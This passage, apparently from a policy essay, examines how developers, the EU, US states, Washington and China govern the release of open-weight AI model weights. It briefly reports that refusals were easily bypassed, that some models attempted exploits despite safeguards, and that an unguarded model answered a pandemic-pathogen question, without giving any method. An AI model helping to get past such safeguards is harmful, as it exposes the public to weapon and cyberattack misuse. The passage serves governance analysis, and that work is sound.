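Conversely, if competitors stop publishing strong models, the open reference stays where it is, and DeepSeek's next improvement will reach L2 or beyond. The policy therefore gets stricter as the industry gets more cautious, though strictness would be more useful when the industry is careless.

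DeepSeek has a good reply to this. If every developer followed its rule, the developer of the strongest open model would have to complete a red-line analysis before release. Other companies could then release somewhat weaker models with less scrutiny, because someone would already have examined a more dangerous one. The reply works only while the leading developer has such a policy and applies it well. When the leader has no policy, DeepSeek's lower tier allows whatever level of danger that company was willing to accept.

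For example, DeepSeek's V4-Pro was about a month behind Z.AI's GLM-5.2 on the UK AI Security Institute's narrow cyber tasks. If DeepSeek had used those tasks and GLM-5.2 had already been public, a model like V4-Pro would have been L1 for cyberattacks, even if prompts easily got past its refusals.

The zones from Concordia AI and Z.AI are more stable because their red lines describe outcomes rather than competitors. Still, Tse and colleagues suggest that developers may be able to raise their thresholds over time if the open-source community gets better at finding and countering threats. Raising them would be justified if the improvement were real and measured, but assuming it would be reckless.

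### What happened to gpt-oss and GLM-5.3

DeepSeek's policy is too new to have a record, but two earlier releases show what a developer's own checks can achieve. OpenAI delayed gpt-oss in 2025 and released it once the model scored below its High threshold in worst-case tests.

The version that OpenAI trained for harmful biology tasks performed about as well as its hosted model o3. If o3 counted as a leading closed model, DeepSeek's present rules would put that version at L3 and require a documented safety margin. OpenAI's tests supplied much of the evidence for such a document. OpenAI's process clearly led it to do more work and to publish later. This case doesn't show that the process could stop a release, because the results never reached the threshold for stopping one.

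Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages in August 2026. Tse and colleagues report that vetted security partners first evaluated the model in controlled settings because of concerns about dual use. Z.AI then widened access and opened the API. It published the full weights after finishing its safety evaluations and release preparations.

This order makes sense for a model with strong cyber skills. Security specialists can look for dangerous abilities while the developer can still change the model, and companies can start fixing their software before criminals get the weights.

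The account comes from a document that Z.AI helped write, and it describes the steps but not their results. It doesn't assign GLM-5.3 to a zone or specify what finding would have kept the weights private. Without such a limit, a staged release may move from each step to the next on schedule unless someone objects.

In Epoch AI's October test, GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks, which suggests that the question had practical importance. Defenders can use the same skill to identify the most urgent fixes. A reviewer using the four dimensions would need to know how quickly people install updates, since a short delay leaves attackers much less time.

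The result shows why a developer should publish its evaluation results along with the sequence of steps, so that outsiders can judge whether the pause was long enough. It doesn't prove that Z.AI was wrong to publish, since closed models with similar or better skills were available, as were some other open ones.

### Other developers

DeepSeek's policy and the outside assessment it commissioned in 2026 are a marked change from 2025, when Özcan and colleagues found that the company had presented no evaluation comparable to OpenAI's for gpt-oss. Paskov and colleagues found few suitable evaluations, which suggests that most of the field is further behind.

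观察者网 reports that Alibaba and Tencent have recently announced measures to reduce the cyberattack abilities of their advanced models, to lower the risk of publishing the weights. If the measures work, people can download models that are poor at cyberattacks but still useful for most other purposes. How long the reduction lasts depends on whether the companies keep the relevant knowledge out of the models or only train them not to use it. The models would also be less useful to defenders, since finding a flaw to fix it takes much the same skill as finding it to attack.

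Thinking Machines Lab's rule is to choose the most open form of release that the evidence supports. This rule sets no limit by itself, and readers need to see the evidence behind each release of the company's Inkling models to know whether it followed the rule.

Meta's Advanced AI Scaling Framework is now in its second version. Tse and colleagues cite it as an example of a developer acknowledging that methods for monitoring open weights after release are still underdeveloped. This supports a strict decision before release, because a company that expects to see little afterward can't sensibly approve a doubtful model on the promise of close monitoring.

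Some companies have recently delayed training for safety reasons. According to 刘, OpenAI reported on 18 November 2026 that it had paused training internal models to meet its safety standards. Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next generation of models from November to January to allow more time for safeguards. Both decisions presumably put the companies at a disadvantage while competitors continued to work.

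These pauses are only indirect evidence about weight releases, because a company can quickly resume training and usually expects to. A direct test of a release approval would be a case where a developer's own rules stopped it from publishing a finished model it wanted to release. Neither gpt-oss nor GLM-5.3 is such a case. 刘 writes that it remains to be seen whether companies will strictly follow their own safety promises, especially when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

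### What an approval adds to a certified system

Under ISO/IEC 42001, a developer can argue about whether publishing weights is a significant change or a deployment. DeepSeek's policy rules out that argument by requiring separate approval for publication, even for a model that has run safely on the company's website for six months.

The decision is also more direct than the ISO standard's acceptance of remaining risk, because at L2 and L3 DeepSeek's committee must approve or refuse the release itself. Its members can measure the model against the red line, though this requires judgement.

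A certified developer could write the tiers and the committee's approval into its deployment plan as requirements under control A.6.2.5. If it then published an L2 model without approval, an auditor could record a nonconformity without arguing about what "significant change" means. The auditor could ask for the test results, the committee's minutes and the record of the safety margin.

An auditor would find it much harder to challenge the size of that margin. Suppose the committee wrote that a model was "sufficiently" below the red line for biological harm, and two outside biologists thought it was far too close. The company would still have followed its procedure and kept the record. A numerical limit would help, though how much would depend on the quality of the test. The company could instead require an outside specialist to agree with the conclusion before it released the model.

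The most important gap is that nobody outside the company can enforce the rule. DeepSeek can rewrite its policy, and its committee can approve a release that outsiders would reject. The framework by Concordia AI and Z.AI is voluntary, so a company that ignores it breaks no promise. Even a company that adopts it can choose its own reviewers.

Concordia AI provides some outside scrutiny, but it has several roles. It helped write the red lines that DeepSeek uses, wrote the open-weight framework with one of DeepSeek's competitors, and carried out a paid assessment of a DeepSeek model. Having one organisation do this work helps keep the ideas consistent, but if a red line is in the wrong place, DeepSeek's own analysis and the outside assessment could both miss the same danger. A second evaluator with its own criteria would be more likely to notice it.

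DeepSeek could fix the moving reference point with a small policy change that requires a red-line analysis whenever a model scores above a fixed level in any risk area, even if a competitor has published a stronger one. A small translation model would score well below that level and need no extra work. If the level were 60, the hypothetical model with a cyber score of 66 would get a full review, and it would still get one a year later, when a score of 66 no longer looked remarkable.

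## What laws and government programmes require before weights are published

A company can't repeal a law the way it can repeal its own release rules. By late 2026, the European Union, three American states, the US federal government and China all had laws or programmes covering the most capable AI models. For a weight release, it matters whether the developer must record a risk decision beforehand, whether anyone can stop the release, and whether the rules treat open weights differently.

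| Where | Recorded risk decision before release | Power to stop a release | Treatment of open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Yes, for developers that sign the Code of Practice | Signatories must hold back a model they find too risky, and the European Commission can demand restrictions | Same duties, but safeguards must suit the form of release |
| California and New York | A published safety framework, which in California must cover the decision to deploy | None | No special rules |
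| US federal programme | Unknown, because the government hasn't published the terms | None on paper | Apparently outside the programme |
| China | No specific rule for weights | Officials could stop a release | Scholars have proposed separate tiers |

### Europe's decision to proceed

The EU's AI Act reserves its strictest duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk* requires developers to test these models against attack, and to assess and mitigate the risks of putting them on the market. Publishing the weights does not remove these duties. According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, open-source models are exempt from two documentation duties unless they pose systemic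 risk. Its *Recital 104* page adds that an open licence is not a sufficient reason to excuse a model with systemic risk from the Act.

The explicit decision comes from the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which developers can voluntarily use to show that they comply with the AI Act. The European Commission (2025) listed OpenAI and Mistral among the signatories, and xAI as having signed only the safety chapter. A company that doesn't sign must still comply and show the Commission how it does so.

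A signatory first writes down its criteria for acceptable risk. For each of four risks (weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation), it defines measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. Before placing the model on the market, it completes a full assessment and then applies its criteria with a safety margin. The margin has to allow for later gains in capability, anything the tests missed and people switching off safeguards. The signatory may proceed only if it finds the risk acceptable. Otherwise it has to reduce the risk and assess the model again.

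The Code is stricter on this point than ISO/IEC 42001, which lets a manager accept a risk above the company's own limit as an exception. A signatory to the Code can't release a model while the risk is unacceptable under the criteria it sets for itself. It can raise the limit, but it has to justify the new one, record the change and, within five business days, send the revised framework to the AI Office, the Commission's regulator for these models.

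The signatory must also give the AI Office its reasons for going ahead, including a detailed justification, an account of how it made the decision, and the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail. Stating these conditions is especially useful for open weights. For instance, a developer might write that its justification depends on nobody finding an easy way to restore the biology knowledge it removed, and outsiders who saw that statement would know what to test.

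The Code has no separate procedure for open weights, but several of its provisions affect them. Safeguards must withstand attacks such as fine-tuning, "taking into account the model's release and distribution strategy". One suggested safeguard is to keep the weights private at first. The definition of a model includes versions with few or no safeguards, so a signatory can't assess only the version with full safeguards. Signatories must also protect unpublished weights from theft. This duty sensibly ends once anyone can download the weights, but publishing therefore also relieves the developer of the cost of protecting them.

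### A hosted model that becomes an open one

Suppose a signatory has hosted a model in Europe for six months and now wants to publish the weights. It may reuse the parts of its first assessment that are still appropriate, but it must repeat the full process and update its report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification no longer holds. One example of such grounds in the Code is a material change in the model's "affordances", roughly what its configuration and setting allow it to do. An appendix on affordances and other sources of risk lists release strategies and the removal of guardrails, so publishing the weights should count as a material change.

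If the update follows from "a deliberate change to a model", the developer must finish the update before making the change available. A company could argue that publishing identical files does not change the model, much as a certified company could deny that publishing is a "significant change" under the ISO standard. The argument is weaker here because signatories have agreed to interpret the Code in light of its purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk.

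Timing is a bigger problem because the report on a model is due only by the day of release, and the AI Office can let a developer acting in good faith send the full version up to 15 business days later. The developer must still send an interim version with its reasons for proceeding without delay. The wait is tolerable for a hosted model, which the developer can withdraw if the AI Office finds a mistake, but people could have copied published weights thousands of times by then. The AI Office should see the developer's general framework about a week before release, but the framework doesn't contain the model's test results, and the developer doesn't have to wait for approval.

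According to the AI Act's preamble, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, developers should contact the AI Office early, especially about planned open-source releases, because measures to ensure compliance may be harder to carry out after release. Early contact gives officials a chance to object before the weights are published.

Competition also puts pressure on the decision. Some developers' frameworks have "marginal-risk" clauses, which let them consider accepting more risk if a competitor deploys a potentially unsafe system. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* reports that the AI Office told a meeting of signatories that companies should use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. A developer would have trouble calling its circumstances exceptional if it routinely measured its open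 releases against the most dangerous model already available.

### What the Commission can enforce

The Commission's enforcement powers over these models began on 2 August 2026. The AI Office can ask for information and for access to a model, require measures to reduce risk, and issue fines of up to 3% of a company's global annual turnover. Under *Article 93* of the EU AI Act, the Commission may also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. But it describes talks with developers as its "first tool of choice". If a developer offers during those talks to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer legally binding. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* compares this procedure to settlements in competition cases.

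A binding promise to delay publication, or to publish only a version with some knowledge removed, could work well for open weights if the developer made it before uploading them. A recall after the upload would come too late. Moonshot uploaded the full weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026, six days before the Commission's powers began, but a recall would not have worked even if those powers had already applied.

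Dozens of AI experts, along with think tanks and members of the European Parliament, signed a letter in July urging the AI Office to act as soon as concerns arise. The Next Web, which reported the letter, also quotes Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. Uuk wants companies to prevent harm as well as correct it. For open weights, the law can do little beyond preventing harm.

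### American state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers of such models with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards "as part of the decision to deploy" a model. The law's definition of deployment includes making a model available for copying or modification, so it covers publishing weights.

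SB 53 therefore makes a large developer explain how it decides whether to release a model, but it doesn't set a level of risk above which release is forbidden. No official approves a model beforehand. If a developer's framework forbids the release of any model above a stated danger level, the state attorney general can seek a penalty when the developer breaks that rule. A developer with a vague framework is much less exposed to penalties, just as a certified company with vague deployment requirements is less likely to fail an ISO audit.

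The framework must also explain how the developer incorporates national and international standards. A company could cite its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate there, but if the framework had no release rule, the certificate wouldn't provide one.

The developer must publish a report on each new or substantially modified model by the time it deploys the model, including a summary of its catastrophic risk assessment. If the developer has already hosted a model and later publishes the same weights, the model is neither new nor modified, so the developer could probably publish them without another report, even though the risk may have changed a great deal.

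New York came closer to setting a condition on release. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor signed the bill that December after agreeing amendments with legislators. The final law, which takes effect in January 2027, drops the ban and largely follows California's approach. One weakness of the original wording was that developers would have made the first judgement about which risks were unreasonable, but it would have given the state legal grounds to object to the release itself.

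Illinois's SB 315 also requires large developers to publish a framework. From 2028, it adds yearly independent audits, which no other state requires, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. An auditor may discover that a company ignored its own release rule, but as with an ISO audit, the discovery could come months after people have downloaded the weights.

### The federal programme

A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework under which the US government would get access to leading models up to 30 days before their release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a licensing system in practice. OpenAI, for example, limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In October, Conner still couldn't determine which models the framework covered, because the administration hadn't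 published it. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether participating companies must record a risk decision.

The programme apparently leaves out open-weight models. MacCarthy attributes this partly to a campaign by Nvidia and the Little Tech Association, an industry group, against possible restrictions on Chinese open models. The exclusion is odd, because thirty days of testing before release is more valuable for a model that nobody can withdraw than for one that its developer can switch off.

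### Why an order to withdraw fails on published weights

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export its hosted models Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone until 1 July.

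The order's legal basis was uncertain. The department used a letter that informs a particular company of a licence requirement, and according to the Harvard Law Review, it is unsettled whether a company "exports" anything when a person abroad sends a prompt and gets a reply. But that one letter was enough to cut off users around the world, because every request passed through Anthropic's systems.

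If Anthropic had published the weights of Fable 5 in May, the same letter would have achieved little, because a company in Brazil with a copy could have kept using it. Khawam concludes that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. The developer is the obvious chokepoint before publication, and the main ones left afterwards are the hosting platforms and cloud companies that MacCarthy would target.

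An earlier rule had the same limit. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* introduced export controls on the weights of certain advanced models. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, the rule required a licence to export a closed model's weights to any country if the model was trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but it didn't control open-weight models. A developer that had published its model's weights could therefore have kept exporting them without a licence.

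Cheung and Wang (2026) write in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* that the government rescinded the rule two days before companies had to comply and hadn't replaced it by August 2026. They conclude that Washington has no legal tool for controlling published weights. The June letter suggests that officials might try to stop an American developer before it uploads a model, but such an order would raise a constitutional problem. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech and argues that any licensing system should include free-speech protections in case they are.

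### China's power and its proposed tiers

No published Chinese law requires developers to get approval specifically for releasing weights. China's 2023 rules on generative AI services apply to open and closed models, but they deal mainly with matters such as content control, intellectual property and users' rights, as Özcan and colleagues describe. The country's AI Safety Governance Framework, which reached version 3.0 in September 2026, is guidance and does not impose a licence requirement. Developers may still follow it closely, especially if they expect the government to make it law.

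Webster (2026) writes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the Chinese government can still stop a release by legal or other means, and infers that it didn't consider DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. That inference is reasonable if officials examined the models, but their silence could also mean that nobody with authority looked closely.

Several Chinese scholars want formal tiers of rules for open-source AI. At a May roundtable held by the intellectual property court of China's Supreme People's Court, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed that developers register basic open-source technology with the government. Frontier technology would need a security assessment and face export controls. Developers would in principle keep the most sensitive technology closed, or open it only within strict limits. Another scholar, Huang Li, would bar the release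 of weights that could help someone work out how to make biological or chemical weapons.

Chen's scheme would require a government decision before weights are uploaded. In August, Cheung and Wang found growing support for the idea but no legislation. They also cite a report that the Ministry of Commerce had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limits on their most advanced models. If officials impose such limits in private meetings, they may stop a release without any public record of the reason.

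Webster doubts that greater concern in Beijing would necessarily end open releases. Officials might instead require developers to remove dangerous material from training data. They may also expect American companies, whose models are ahead, to encounter new dangers first, leaving time to block the next Chinese release. This could work for a danger that appears suddenly in a leading model, but not for one that people discover only after developers in both countries have published models that pose it.

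### The case against compulsory review

In July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. The agency found too little evidence either to justify restrictions on open weights or to rule them out in the future. It advised the government to collect evidence, evaluate it and be ready to act.

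The evidence has changed since 2024, though opponents of regulation can fairly cite the first half of that finding as it stood then. GLM-5.3, for example, turned Firefox fixes into attacks. Webster cites a joint American and British analysis that found Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting to develop exploits, although its cyber skills were well behind those of the best American models. MacCarthy describes a researcher who asked an open Chinese model without guardrails how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic. The model answered, though MacCarthy doesn't say whether the instructions would have worked.

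There is now much better evidence that open models can do dangerous things, but still little evidence of how much a restriction would reduce actual harm. That supports compulsory testing more strongly than it supports a ban, because a test before release takes some time and money even if it finds nothing, while a mistaken ban deprives people of a useful model.

The cost of review would fall hardest on smaller developers. European signatories must use state-of-the-art evaluations and generally give independent evaluators free access to their models, which is easier for a company with thousands of staff than for a start-up. The Code lets small and medium-sized companies submit less detailed reports. California uses a revenue threshold to limit the burden, but a developer's revenue is a poor indicator of how dangerous its models are. A start-up with $100 million in revenue could publish a model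 trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and owe only a basic report, with no safety framework or summary of catastrophic risks. A better rule would exempt models that show no dangerous abilities in inexpensive tests, regardless of who made them.

The hardest objection to answer is that other countries also release open-weight models. Schiffer (2026), in *America Needs a New Theory of Technological Power*, argues that restricting American open weights would push users towards Chinese ones. Cheung and Wang report that downloads of Chinese open models overtook those of American models in 2025, so users already have an alternative.

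Just Security adds that export controls on open models would do little about domestic misuse and would force developers to check who their users are, destroying the open access that makes the models useful. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) also calls on governments to abandon these controls. It emphasises the position of firms that provide access to models, though these firms cannot control private copies.

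These objections are strongest against a national ban and weaker against a duty to test a model and record the decision, because a developer that passes can still publish, and a few weeks' delay is unlikely to send many users abroad permanently. A country can also require the same of foreign companies that want to sell there, as the EU does. Moonshot could upload its weights anyway, but it would risk fines and lost business in a large market.

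A reviewer can consider that foreign developers have already published equally dangerous models. But the domestic model still needs a review, because nobody will know whether it is more dangerous until someone tests it.
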